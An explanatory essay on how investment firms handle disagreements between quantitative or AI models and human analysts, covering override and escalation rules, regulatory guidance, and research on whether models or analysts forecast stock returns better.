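# When a trading model contradicts an analyst: override rules, escalation and accountability in investment firms

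## Signals, recommendations and the decision between them

Investment firms commonly study the same securities in two ways. Analysts read company accounts, question executives and estimate what a share is worth. Quantitative models, computer programs built on statistical or financial theory, turn data on many securities into scores or forecasts. When the two disagree, someone in the firm has to choose between them or find a compromise, and someone has to answer for the result. Firms can write rules in advance for who may override a model and when a dispute must go to someone more senior or more independent, which is called escalation. Some models make the choice harder because even their builders cannot explain why a security got a particular score.

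In mid-2012, Jeff Schwarte's analysts and valuation models disagreed about Apple. Schwarte managed the Principal Large Cap Value Fund, a US mutual fund of about $3.5 billion that had held a big stake in the company since 2004. His analysts were still bullish, but his models had been showing since the start of the year that Apple's profit margins were shrinking. While he was deciding what to do, he received an automated e-mail from Cabot Research, a consulting firm that Principal Funds had hired to search its managers' holdings and trades for behavioural flaws. The e-mail flagged the Apple position as a possible case of bias. Schwarte concluded that his analysts had fallen for the endowment effect, a reluctance to part with a winning position even when there are good reasons to sell, and he trimmed the stake. He told the story to Bloomberg News, and InvestmentNews carried it in *How money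 managers fight their emotions and sometimes lose* (2015).

The Cabot alert was about the people holding the stock, so it gave a reason to discount the analysts' enthusiasm but added nothing to what the models had shown about Apple's margins. Cabot's chief executive estimated that the endowment effect appears in one in four professional portfolios, though his firm is paid to diagnose it.

The decision looked good on the article's figures. From 30 June 2012, Apple's share price fell 7%, from $584 to $543, while the S&P 500 index of large US companies gained 39%. Schwarte said the models were "quicker to identify the problem than our analysts were willing to accept".

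But the verdict depends heavily on the end date chosen. The InvestmentNews page is dated February 2015, yet its prices must be older, because Apple split its shares seven for one in June 2014 and the price of each share dropped accordingly. Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *Apple splits 7 to 1*, gives the stock's high before the split as $705.07, on 21 September 2012. That is 21% above the price at the end of June, so the analysts looked right for about twelve weeks. The stock then fell, and Morningstar's *Apple Turns Sour for Large Cap Funds* (2013) pointed to fears of growing competition, which would fit with thinner margins but doesn't prove that the models had found the cause. In 2014, however, InvestmentNews' *Worst stock-picking call in 2014?* (2014) gave that title to shunning Apple, in a year when about 87% of funds that buy the biggest value stocks trailed their benchmark. Schwarte's account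 also omits the size of the trim and what the fund bought instead, so the decision's return can't be calculated from it.

Schwarte's models produced *signals*, which are buy, sell or hold ratings for a security, often with a forecast return or a score. His analysts gave *recommendations*, which are their stated views, such as buy or sell, usually with reasons and a target price. Schwarte received both as the *portfolio manager*, the person authorised to decide what the fund holds.

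The signal also came with a reason, shrinking margins, which Schwarte could check against Apple's accounts or put to his analysts. Many portfolio managers lack this advantage. Users of a *black-box model* can see its inputs and outputs, but nobody can explain a single output in terms they can check. If Schwarte had used one, he would have known only that Apple's score had fallen, and his analysts would have had no argument to rebut.

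An *override* is a decision by an authorised person to ignore, alter or reverse a model's output. The wording comes from 2011 guidance for US banks, which the FDIC (2024), a US bank supervisor, reproduces. It says that with virtually any model there will be cases where the output is "ignored, altered, or reversed" based on users' expert judgement. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that guidance in April 2026. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, has no passage on overrides, excludes generative and agentic AI, and sets no enforceable standards even for banks. An investment firm can still reasonably use the older vocabulary, since the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) listed "managing client assets" among the uses of models.

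A *veto* is an override that can only block or shrink a trade the model proposes. If a model proposes buying 10,000 shares, the holder of a veto may cut the order to 4,000 or to zero, but may not buy a different stock instead.

Schwarte went against his analysts on Apple, which these definitions don't count as an override, and the usual vocabulary has no other word for it. A firm that logs only overrides would therefore have no record of his decision, and would document only one of the two kinds of disagreement.

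Which half gets recorded depends on whose view prevails when nobody intervenes. *Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) separates discretionary managers, who rely on human skill for day-to-day investment decisions, from systematic managers, who use rules carried out by computer with little or no daily human intervention. By its count, 31% of hedge funds were systematic at the end of 2014, and they managed 26% of the assets. The count is rough because it depends on whether a fund's description contains words such as "algorithm" or "model", and a fund can have a model without following it. The word "quantitative" was an even weaker guide, appearing only 1.7 times as often in the descriptions of systematic macro funds (funds that trade on broad economic trends) as in those of discretionary ones.

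Many firms fall in between. At J.P. Morgan's Intrepid funds, according to InvestmentNews, analysts and the chief investment officer could adjust individual inputs, such as a company's earnings prospects, but quantitative models often made the final decision. Analysts there who disagreed with the model made their case through its inputs, whereas Schwarte's analysts argued with Schwarte directly.

### From data to order

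A trade passes through several hands, and each of them has a different sort of authority over it.

The model developer first chooses the data, the assumptions and the method. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance treats this as more than a technical exercise, because the developer's judgement shapes everything the model later produces. Harin de Silva, president of the quantitative manager Analytic Investors, told Bloomberg that it is always possible to come up with a theory for the factors in such models, but that people had discovered the factors first and then "sort of backed into the explanation". When a model contradicts an analyst, two sets of human judgements therefore conflict, and those in the model were made months or years earlier and are applied to every security alike.

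The checks a model must pass before use depend on what happens to its output. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which governs firms that trade by algorithm, requires them to have a person designated by senior management authorise any new algorithm that leads to order execution. Its testing requirements do not apply to a model that only decides what to buy or sell, provided that people execute the resulting orders by hand. A valuation model that only informs a portfolio manager can therefore influence a very large position without undergoing those tests.

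The incentives of the analyst who works alongside the model depend partly on the employer. A *buy-side* analyst works for the firm that invests the money and writes for its own portfolio managers. Schwarte's analysts were buy-side. A *sell-side* analyst works for a broker or an investment bank and sends research to many client firms. The sell-side analyst's employer may want business from the companies under study, while the buy-side analyst may have recommended a stock the fund already owns and be reluctant to withdraw the recommendation. Sell-side recommendations also circulate widely, so a model may already use them as inputs, in which case its signal partly reflects the analyst's opinion. Buy-side recommendations seldom leave the firm, so researchers who study analysts' performance have mostly had to study the sell side. Their results apply to a fund's own analysts only with some caution.

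The portfolio manager then decides, and in Britain and the EU the firm's report of the trade must identify the person or algorithm that made the investment decision. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority publishes this rule in its handbook as *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*. If several people made the decision, the firm must name the one with primary responsibility, using criteria set in advance. This situation is common enough. In TWST's *Finding Value in Large-Cap Names by Taking Advantage of Market Dislocations* (2012), for example, Schwarte discussed the Principal fund with a second portfolio manager, Arild Holm. The rule has no similar provision for an investment decision shared by a person and an algorithm. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), from which the rule comes, has one only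 for the execution of orders. A portfolio manager who follows a signal nine times in ten could be making the decisions or merely approving the algorithm's, and the firm must judge for itself which of the two to name.

Once the decision to trade has been made, the trader chooses where to send the order, through which firm and on what conditions, or leaves these choices to an execution algorithm. The FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for execution of a transaction* calls for a separate entry for the person or algorithm that makes these choices. One trade report may therefore name a person as the decision-maker and a computer program as the executor, or the reverse.

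The European Commission's rules for algorithmic trading require risk and compliance staff to oversee a firm's algorithms, but give them no say on the merits of a stock. The risk function monitors trading in real time, alongside the trader in charge, and must not report to that trader. It also draws up an annual validation report on the firm's algorithms and the arrangements for approving them. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. They must also either have direct access to the "kill functionality", which immediately cancels any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders, or be in contact at all times with someone who does. Both groups must have enough authority to challenge the people who run the algorithms when trading becomes disorderly or looks like market abuse.

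### Three conflicts that look alike

"I overrode the system" can refer to three different events, and a firm that applies the same rule to all three will handle at least two badly.

In the Apple case, the model's valuation of the security conflicted with the analyst's. The portfolio manager settles such a conflict by choosing a position, and evidence of which valuation was right emerges slowly, through returns that also reflect many other things.

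When an order limit blocks a trade, the question is whether the firm means to send that order, not what the security is worth. Suppose a portfolio manager asks for 5,000 shares, the trader types 50,000, and a control on order size stops the order. The firm can establish the facts within minutes. The European Commission therefore lets a firm release a blocked order only for a specific trade, in exceptional circumstances, after the risk function has verified it and a designated individual has authorised it. A portfolio manager's right to disagree with a signal does not include a right to lift such a limit.

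An analyst may also object to the model's design, for example because it counts a one-off gain from selling a factory as lasting profit and so overrates the company. In its 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve expects business managers to question methods and assumptions in this way, particularly when results are unexpected. The guidance relies on *effective challenge*, meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. The remedy in this case is to fix the model, because if the portfolio manager only overrides the signal on that one company, every other company with a one-off gain keeps its inflated score.

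Design faults are easily confused with disputes about single securities because such disputes are usually how the faults come to light. The FDIC text of the 2011 guidance treated overrides in general as an indication that the model "is not performing as intended or has limitations". That presumption is sensible for a model that estimates whether borrowers will repay, but much weaker for one that picks stocks. A stock-picking model can be useful while being wrong about nearly half of its stocks, so even a sound model will always produce some signals that a competent analyst would reject, sometimes correctly. An override may equally reflect a limitation in the person who made it.

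### How speed limits review

All of this assumes that there is time to argue. Schwarte had about six months between his models' first warnings and his sale. Whether a firm has time for human review depends on how fast a signal goes stale. Suppose the return a signal predicts halves every *h* days. After a delay of *d* days, the share that remains is 2^(−d/h). If the half-life is three months, or 63 trading days, a two-day review loses about 2% of the expected gain, which a sensible second opinion could easily earn back. If the half-life is one day, the same review loses three-quarters of the gain, and the firm has to decide within an hour or so. If it is one second, practically nothing remains after a minute. Real signals do not fade so neatly, but human review suits positions that a fund means to hold for days, months or years, and cannot work trade by trade for a strategy that buys and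 sells within milliseconds.

The number of decisions matters as well as their speed. A committee that can spend an afternoon discussing Apple cannot do the same for several hundred holdings every week, even if each signal stays useful for months. A firm with a broad portfolio therefore has to focus on the disagreements that involve the most money or the widest gap between model and analyst.

In very fast trading, people exercise judgement only before and after the trades. The European Commission requires real-time alerts within five seconds of the event that triggers them, but a program sending one order per millisecond could send 5,000 orders in that time. Firms must therefore set limits before an algorithm goes live, on the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the size of positions and the number of trading venues. They must also count how many times a strategy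 has run. After a fixed number of repeated executions, the system must shut off automatically until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

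## Who has been right when models and analysts disagreed

When there is time to debate a signal, a portfolio manager needs some idea beforehand of whether the model or the analyst is usually right. Researchers have studied this in two ways. Some compared analysts' published opinions with simple statistical rules that had predicted returns in the past, then checked how the stocks performed. Others built their own forecasting models and tested them against analysts.

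### Analysts against the anomalies

The rules in the older studies are *anomalies*, measurable traits of stocks that have predicted later returns. For example, companies that issue a lot of new shares have tended to trail the market for several years afterwards. Sorting all stocks by such a trait gives one group to buy and another to sell short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. Quantitative managers use many of these traits as model inputs, so a score built from them is a fair stand-in for a simple stock-picking model.

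Jegadeesh, Kim, Krische and Lee (2004) made an early comparison of analysts' ratings with 12 anomalies. The ratings agreed with anomalies based on momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep winning, and contradicted those that favour cheap or unfashionable stocks. Engelberg, McLean and Pontiff repeated the comparison with 125 anomalies in *Analysts and Anomalies* (2019). For each stock in each month, they took the number of anomalies that classed it as a buy and subtracted the number that classed it as a sell. They then converted analysts' price targets into return forecasts, by dividing the median 12-month target by the current share price and subtracting one, and compared the forecasts with the returns that followed. The price targets ran from 1999 to 2017 and gave 670,177 monthly observations.

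Engelberg and colleagues found that analysts expected higher returns from stocks with the worst anomaly scores than from those with the best, but the best-scoring stocks returned more. Analysts forecast a 45% return for the worst-scoring fifth of stocks and 33% for the best-scoring fifth, a reported gap of 11 percentage points. Over the following year, the worst-scoring fifth returned 9% and the best-scoring fifth 16%. Analysts were too optimistic about nearly everything, but their average error was 34 points on the worst-scoring stocks and 18 on the best-scoring.

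Even the worst-scoring stocks rose on average, so a fund that bought them on analysts' advice would usually have made money. It would have made less than it could have elsewhere, but its managers might never have noticed the difference.

The conflict was much weaker in analysts' ratings than in their price targets. On a scale from 1 for a strong sell to 5 for a strong buy, the worst-scoring stocks averaged 3.74 and the best-scoring 3.75. Analysts rated the stocks with the weakest momentum below those with the strongest, yet their price targets implied returns of 63% for the weakest and 21% for the strongest. This may be partly arithmetic, because if a share price halves and the analyst leaves the target unchanged, the implied return rises sharply. Across all the anomalies, Engelberg and colleagues found the contradiction about half as strong among companies whose median target had recently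 changed. A firm that records a disagreement should therefore note whether the analyst's rating or price target conflicts with the model.

Some of the disagreements arose because analysts were slow to take in public information that the anomalies already reflected. When a stock had ten more buy signals than sell signals from the anomalies, analysts tended to raise their median price target by an extra 0.62% in the following month, and the effect lasted for up to a year. Analysts also improved, and by 2017 their forecasts contradicted the anomalies about half as strongly as in 1999.

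### Do dissenting analysts know something?

Despite these results, analysts may be right about the particular low-ranked stocks they praise, even if they are wrong about low-ranked stocks in general. For example, a model may rank a company low because its profits are weak, while an analyst who knows the business well expects a recovery and rates it a buy. If dissenting analysts often had such knowledge, low-ranked stocks with good ratings would do better than those with bad ratings, and betting against the well-rated ones would earn less.

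Guo, Li and Wei (2018), in *Security analysts and capital market anomalies*, compared analysts' ratings with 11 prominent anomalies in US stocks from 1993 to 2014. Six of the anomalies concern managers' decisions, such as issuing shares or expanding assets, and five concern company performance, including profitability, momentum and bankruptcy risk. For each anomaly, they built two portfolios. The first used stocks where analysts agreed with the signal, buying those in the top fifth on the anomaly with ratings in the top third and shorting those in the bottom fifth with ratings in the bottom third. The second used stocks where analysts disagreed with the signal, buying top-fifth stocks that analysts rated poorly and shorting bottom-fifth stocks that they rated well.

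The test compares the two portfolios' *alpha*, the return beyond what exposure to standard risk factors explains. For the performance anomalies combined, alpha was 1.57% a month where analysts contradicted the signal and 0.90% where they agreed with it. Most of the difference came from the stocks sold short, so an analyst's enthusiasm for a low-ranked stock was, on average, a further reason to avoid it. If the analysts who disagreed had held better information, the disagreement portfolio would have earned less than the other, perhaps nothing. The paper's published version, Guo, Li and Wei (2020) in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, also reports particularly poor returns on overvalued stocks that analysts favoured.

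The disagreement portfolio had the higher alpha for all 11 anomalies, but the gap was statistically significant for only seven, including all five performance anomalies. The gap was mostly small for share issues and company expansion, where analysts contradicted the signal most regularly. Their disagreement didn't clearly strengthen those signals, but it didn't weaken them either, which counts against the theory that analysts had superior knowledge.

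The timing of the returns supports the view that the analysts had made mistakes. Guo and colleagues looked at share prices around the four earnings announcements after the portfolios were formed. For the performance anomalies, the disagreement portfolio gained 2.53% in the two days around an announcement, compared with 2.15% where analysts and the signal agreed. Returns that arrive so suddenly with earnings news look more like the correction of an error than a reward for bearing hidden risk.

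The alpha gap for the performance anomalies was 0.99 points a month after months when an index of investor sentiment was high, but 0.12 points, indistinguishable from zero, after months when it was low. Analysts seem to have shared investors' optimism. A portfolio manager therefore has more reason to distrust a buy rating on a low-ranked stock when sentiment is high than when it is low.

Older research was more favorable to analysts, partly because it covered an earlier period. Jegadeesh and colleagues used ratings from 1985 to 1998, when highly rated stocks outperformed poorly rated ones. Guo and colleagues found that in data from 1993 to 2014, the level of the average rating had no predictive power. Changes in ratings had some, but only between 1993 and 2000.

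### The AI analyst

Anomalies are crude benchmarks for analysts, since each uses only one or two facts about a company. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, built a stronger benchmark called an AI analyst. They trained it on company, industry and economic data and on text from company disclosures, news and social media, and had it predict share prices 12 months ahead. They left out analysts' forecasts so that the model could not use the predictions it was being compared with. Each time a human analyst published a target price, the researchers checked whether that target or the AI's forecast for the same stock at the same time came closer to the actual price.

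An AI model beat analysts in 54.5% of forecast comparisons between 2001 and 2018, according to Maryland Smith Research's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024). That is a real advantage across hundreds of thousands of forecasts, but a manager who sees a few disagreements a year could easily miss it. If a model's true win rate is 55% and the outcomes are independent, the analysts would still win a majority of 20 disagreements about one time in four.

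Small advantages add up across a portfolio of thousands of stocks. Cao and his co-authors also tested a portfolio that bought stocks when the AI was more optimistic than the analysts and shorted them when it was less optimistic, rebalancing monthly. In IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023), a summary they wrote before publication, they reported an abnormal return of 8.08% to 14.19% a year, depending on the method.

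Cao and colleagues tested whether the AI won only because analysts have reasons to flatter the companies they cover. They used machine learning to predict each forecast's bias and remove it. The corrected human forecasts beat the AI 46.5% of the time, compared with 45.5% for the originals, which closes only about a fifth of the distance to an even contest. Alpha Architect's *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, another summary of the published paper, reports no improvement at all. In an earlier draft, however, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022) had attributed about 69% of the gap to correctable bias. The later figures give much less reason than the draft did to expect that a fund's own analysts, who lack some of the incentives to flatter companies, would come close to matching the AI.

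Human analysts did better than the AI on small and illiquid companies, whose shares are hard to trade without moving the price. They also did better on companies whose value lay in intangible assets, such as research or a strong team, and on companies in distress or in fast-changing industries. In all these cases, the useful facts are scarce, unwritten or without precedent. The AI did better when there was a lot of public information to process.

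Cao and colleagues then gave the AI the analysts' forecasts as well. The combined model beat the AI alone in 54.8% of forecasts. It also avoided about 90% of the extreme errors that analysts made and 40% of those that the AI made. The draft counts an error as extreme if it exceeds 90% of analysts' errors on the same company over the previous three years. For a fund with large positions in a few companies, avoiding extreme errors may matter more than the slight improvement in the typical forecast.

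When new kinds of data came on the market, such as satellite images of shops' car parks, analysts who covered the affected companies gained ground on the AI, which did not have the data. The gains were concentrated at brokers that had hired staff with AI skills. Some of what looks like human judgement in the results may therefore come from better data or from AI that the analysts used themselves.

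These analysts all worked on the sell side, and evidence on investors themselves is rarer. *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks* (Walsh, 2025) describes an experiment by Ed deHaan and Suzie Noh of Stanford and two co-authors. They trained a model on market data from 1980 to 1990, then let it adjust the portfolios of about 3,300 US share funds once a quarter until 2020, while keeping each fund's risk level and number of stocks the same. The managers had beaten their benchmarks by $2.8 million a quarter, and the model's changes added $17.1 million. The model beat 93% of the managers.

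The model used only public information, mostly simple variables such as company size and trading volume, but it applied modern machine learning to markets in which no other investor had it. Noh said that much of the advantage would disappear if every investor used the tool. The model also changed about half of the holdings each quarter, so its record is better evidence of how much value managers failed to gain from public data than of whether they should have deferred to the model on any particular stock.

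### Language models read, screen and vote

The AI analyst of 2001 to 2018 was a collection of statistical methods, and its creators said it struggled with distressed companies because such models lacked reasoning functions. By 2025 researchers were using large language models to process more than a million analyst reports, and in 2026 general-purpose models were writing their own rules for choosing stocks and issuing daily calls on live markets. The creators' explanation fits current models less well, because they can read a bankruptcy filing and discuss what may happen next. Of the older findings, the human advantage with distressed companies is therefore the most likely to have weakened, though the newer studies don't settle whether it has.

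*Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?* (Lv, 2025) suggests that analysts know more than their ratings reveal. Lv collected 1.2 million reports from 2000 to 2023 on companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small US companies. A language model converted each report into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a simple regression used those numbers to predict the stock's return over the next 12 months. Buying the stocks with the highest predicted returns and shorting those with the lowest returned 1.04% a month from 2005 onwards, of which 0.68 percentage points were alpha.

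Lv then traced the predictive power to different parts of the reports. Passages on strategy and long-term prospects made up 15% of the text and accounted for 41% of the portfolio's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of volatility. Financial analysis, the largest category, accounted for about 16%. The most valuable reports often came with a downgrade after bad news but described good prospects further ahead. An analyst who writes such a report may seem to disagree with a model that rates the stock a buy, yet give good reasons for buying it. The investor David Dreman, whom Guo and colleagues quote, had also separated analysts' information from their ratings: "We use analyst information, but we don't use the recommendations very often."

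Language models are hard to test on past data because their training text may include the outcomes. A model trained on text up to 2023 may be partly recalling what happened to a stock in 2020 rather than predicting it. Lv checked for this by testing four language models only on periods after their training data ended, and the returns held up, at 1.76% to 5.28% a month. But the newest of the four had at most nine months of such data, so the highest figures deserve little weight.

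*Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (Caner, Capponi and colleagues, 2026) used ChatGPT-3.5, whose knowledge ended in September 2021, and tested it on later months so that it could not already know the outcomes. The model screened the S&P 500 by company size, valuation and momentum, while a second language model screened the same stocks by the tone of their news. A statistical program then set the portfolio's weights for the stocks that both had selected. From October 2021 to April 2024, after trading costs of 0.1%, the best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.09, compared with 0.27 for the index. When human analysts were added as a third voter and a stock needed two of the three votes, the ratio fell to 0.11.

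The experiment is too limited to support Caner and colleagues' claim that the analysts' emotional biases were to blame. It covers 31 months, with one sharp fall and one recovery. The statistical program reached 1.01 with no screening, and both 1.01 and 1.09 are the best results among many combinations of methods, chosen after the returns were known. More importantly for a firm whose model and analyst disagree about one stock, the program received the "buy" and "sell" selections together and could buy a stock that the screeners had wanted to sell. The analysts mainly helped decide which stocks the program would consider. When paired with ChatGPT-3.5 alone, they improved the results for only one of the three portfolio objectives.

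Live tests rule out both memorized outcomes and hindsight. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) recorded daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. The models answered separately, but when all three gave a call on the same stock, the calls were unanimous buys 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after a market fall. Claude issued 20 sells in 1,109 calls. Sell-side analysts have long been similarly reluctant to publish sell ratings.

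Agreement among the models added almost no information, because they made the same mistakes. The effective number of independent voters among three is 3/(1 + 2*ρ*), where *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. This is three if the errors are unrelated and one if they are identical. Zhang measured a correlation of 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Each model was right 60.1% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 64.9% of the time, but it was right 59.9% of the time, no better than a single model. A portfolio manager should treat three language models that all contradict the analyst as one opinion.

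That opinion was also not especially accurate. In calm markets, 53.2% of all stock prices rose over the following month or so, while Claude's calls were right 48.1% of the time, Gemini's 49.7% and DeepSeek's 55.8%. Zhang also recorded personal calls, and 830 of the 833 were buys. After adjustment for standard risk factors, Zhang's were the only calls in the study with an alpha clearly above zero. This is limited evidence in the human's favor, because it comes from one person and a few technology stocks, and the adjusted figures leave out the market's steep fall in October and November.

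It is therefore hard to say how much progress in AI forecasting has changed the win rate. Researchers tend to use old models or short test periods to avoid testing models on outcomes they have memorised, and the models that firms use at the end of 2026 are newer than most of the evidence. Caner and colleagues also cite Li and colleagues (2025), who found that the advantages of language models disappeared over longer periods and wider ranges of stocks. The newer models may well forecast better, but a firm will have to establish that from its own live record.

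### How well the evidence applies to a fund

Sell-side analysts may be a poor comparison for a fund's own because their employers have conflicts of interest, but the evidence suggests that these conflicts explain only part of their poor record. Engelberg and colleagues looked only at companies that offered banks less business because they had made no acquisitions or spin-offs and had raised relatively little outside finance. Analysts' forecasts still contradicted the anomalies, as did those of analysts whom *Institutional Investor* magazine had named as stars. Removing bias from Cao's forecasts also had only a small effect. A fund's own analysts may still be better, since they can specialise and can keep quiet when they have nothing to add, but nobody outside the fund can check this.

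A more serious difficulty is that once researchers publish an anomaly, investors trade on it and the profit tends to shrink. Guo and colleagues found that only six of their 11 anomalies still earned significant alpha after publication. Three had turned negative, all of them performance anomalies, the group that produced the contrast between 1.57% and 0.90%. The most striking evidence against dissenting analysts therefore rests on signals that have since lost much of their value. A model built mainly from well-known traits deserves less deference today than the averages for 1993 to 2014 suggest.

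Trading costs would also reduce the returns in these studies, because the alphas Guo and colleagues report are before costs. Suppose a fund holds $100 of stocks it has bought and $100 it has sold short, replaces 30% of each side every month, and pays 0.5% on every trade. It trades $120 a month and pays $0.60, which would take almost two-fifths of a 1.57% alpha. Borrowing shares to short them adds a further cost, and most of the profit came from the short side. These costs could make it unprofitable to trade on a disagreement, but they don't change who was right about the stock. A fund that never sells short can also use the result at little cost, by declining to buy a low-ranked stock that its analyst likes. The pattern held among large companies too, where the alpha gap between disagreement and agreement was 0.60 percentage points a month.

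The models in these studies also differ from many that firms use. An anomaly score is simple, and anyone can see why a stock ranks low. Its success is weak evidence that a black-box model a firm built last year or bought from a vendor will work, because that model may have learned patterns that existed only in its training data. Researchers also tend to publish models that worked. A firm's own model has not been selected this way and may be worse than the average analyst.

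### A reasonable starting estimate

A firm with a well-tested model may reasonably start by assuming that, for a large, liquid company with plenty of public information, the model's forecast will be closer than the analyst's about 55% of the time. This is essentially the AI analyst's win rate from 2001 to 2018. Models have improved since then, but more competitors now use them, and no study yet justifies a much higher figure.

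The estimate of who is right should favour the model more strongly when the model ranks a stock low and analysts are keen on it, particularly in an exuberant market. Even odds are a fairer starting point for a company that is small, illiquid or in distress, or whose value lies mostly in research and people, and the analyst may deserve the benefit of the doubt in these cases. A model without a live record should also start at even odds, even if it performed well on past data.

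If a model is right in 55% of its disagreements with analysts, a modest amount of specific evidence is enough to tip the odds towards the analyst. Suppose an analyst reports a fact that was unavailable to the model, and such a fact is twice as likely to come up when the analyst is right as when the model is. The odds then shift from 55 to 45 in the model's favour to about 62 to 38 in the analyst's.

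## How people use the power to override

A starting estimate of 55% in the model's favour is useful only if the portfolio manager acts on it, and people who can override a model tend to make one of two opposite errors. *Algorithm aversion* is a reluctance to rely on a model even when it performs better than people do, as when a manager stops using a good model because it missed one profit warning. *Automation bias* is a tendency to accept a model's output without checking it, for example by buying every stock with a high score without reading the company's accounts.

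Aversion to a model often begins when users see it make a mistake. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) attributes it partly to users' low tolerance for a model's errors and partly to the difficulty of understanding a black box. A manager may also fear being blamed for a loss the model caused. Automation bias has more to do with the effort of checking the model's output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work linking it to inexperience, low self-confidence and heavy workloads, though findings on time pressure conflict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) adds that over-reliance is often a rational trade-off, because thinking a case through takes effort.

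### Investors with AI advice and trading robots

In spring 2024, Choi, Kim and colleagues asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products (*Do People Follow AI Advice?*, 2026). The employees all belonged to workplace pension plans in which members bear the investment risk. They chose a portfolio on their own, then saw one recommended by an AI system and could revise their choice. A bonus of up to 30,000 won, based on the simulated performance of the chosen portfolio, gave them a reason to choose carefully.

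The researchers randomly recommended an aggressive portfolio to some participants and a cautious one to others, and found that 37% of the difference in advice reached participants' final choices. About 81% of participants revised their portfolios, nearly all of them toward the advice, and those who revised moved about halfway to it on average.

Giving two independent opinions equal weight is sensible when they are equally good, but it is a poor habit when one is much better. If an analyst's typical error is twice the model's and the errors are unrelated, the most accurate blend puts 80% of the weight on the model. Choi and colleagues cite Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), who found that people who blend their own forecast with an algorithm's barely adjust the weights to reflect which is better informed. A portfolio manager who always splits the difference will therefore give too little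 weight to a strong model and too much to a weak one.

Overconfidence may explain some of the resistance. Of the participants, 27% believed that their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, but only 3% had such a portfolio. Those who were wrong about this moved 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for the others. Because they were asked afterwards, some of them may have been justifying a decision they had already made. The experiment also can't show whether they should have followed the advice, since neither recommendation was clearly better after accounting for risk.

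Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues (2024), in *Humans in charge of trading robots*, studied a different kind of control by having 137 students trade a stock in 17 laboratory sessions. The stock paid random dividends averaging 50 cents in each of 15 periods and then expired, so participants could calculate that it was worth $7.50 at the start and 50 cents less after each period. Prices in such markets regularly climb far above this value and then collapse. In 13 of the sessions, participants could also launch simple robots that bought or sold at prices the participants had set. Some could stop a robot at any time, some had to let it run until the period ended, and some paid a penalty if they didn't use one.

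Mispricing was no smaller in any of the robot sessions, although the researchers had expected commitment to a robot to impose discipline and reduce it. Compulsory use also produced more sudden price jumps and crashes than manual trading did. Where participants could stop their robots, they started an average of 11.2 per period and stopped 9.4, or 84%. (The paper's text gives one-third, but that is the number of stops divided by the number of orders the robots placed.) Participants seem to have used robots more out of habit than because of results, since having used one before had a large effect on whether they used one in the next period, while making a profit had no detectable effect.

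Participants who launched more robots but placed a larger share of their orders by hand earned more. This is weak evidence for mixing human and machine trading, because the relationship explained only about 9% of the variation in earnings and skilled traders may have been better at both. The robots made no forecasts, so the experiment tested whether people would let their own rule run, which is only part of what a portfolio manager does when deciding whether to trust a signal.

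If a firm forbids overrides, its managers may stop consulting the model wherever they have a choice. In Gaudeul and Giannetti's *Fostering the adoption of robo-advisors* (2021), participants traded stocks alone for a week, traded with an algorithm's help for another and then chose whether to keep it. *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms*, by the same researchers, reports that few people adopted the algorithm, but that more did so when it traded actively and they could override it.

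Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with a large European savings bank to compare investment advice from an AI alone with advice on which a banker had the final say. The banker's involvement did not reduce the quality of the advice, and it made customers more likely to follow it, especially on riskier investments.

### Overrides in shops and clinics

Field data on overrides are easier to find outside finance. One US car-parts retailer supplies nearly half a million parts, but a typical store has room for about 25,000, so a model recommends which parts each store should stock. A handful of managers can override it. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, written by the researchers who studied the company, reports that in one product category the managers overrode the model about 48% of the time. They made the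 right choice in 53% of all decisions. In 38% they overrode the model when they probably shouldn't have, and in about 10% they accepted a recommendation they could have improved.

These figures imply the following split, which adds up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Managers followed the model | 43% | 10% |
| Managers overrode the model | 10% | 38% |

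Only about one override in five was right. If the managers had always followed the model, they would have been right about 81% of the time instead of 53%.

This measure may have been unfair to the managers, however. According to AICPA & CIMA's *AI or human decisions* (2024), a summary from the accountants' association that commissioned the research, a good override was one that anticipated a change in the model's own estimate of a part's chance of selling within three months. A manager who was right about something that never entered the model's data might have received no credit.

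The managers' judgement was more valuable for new parts and for parts with volatile demand, where the model had less information. But they overrode the model almost as often when they had nothing to add. The odds of an override were only 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, which would raise an override rate of 48% to about 50%.

Pressure from other people made overrides worse. Independent store owners, who worried more about cash than the company did, often wanted to stock less. When managers overrode the model, they cut stock 7% of the time for company-owned stores but 37% of the time for independent stores, and these decisions were worse. A similar case in a fund would be a manager who overrides a sell signal to please the analyst who championed the stock. According to AICPA & CIMA, seniority and length of service made no difference to the quality of overrides,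 while generalists such as sales managers did better than specialist inventory planners.

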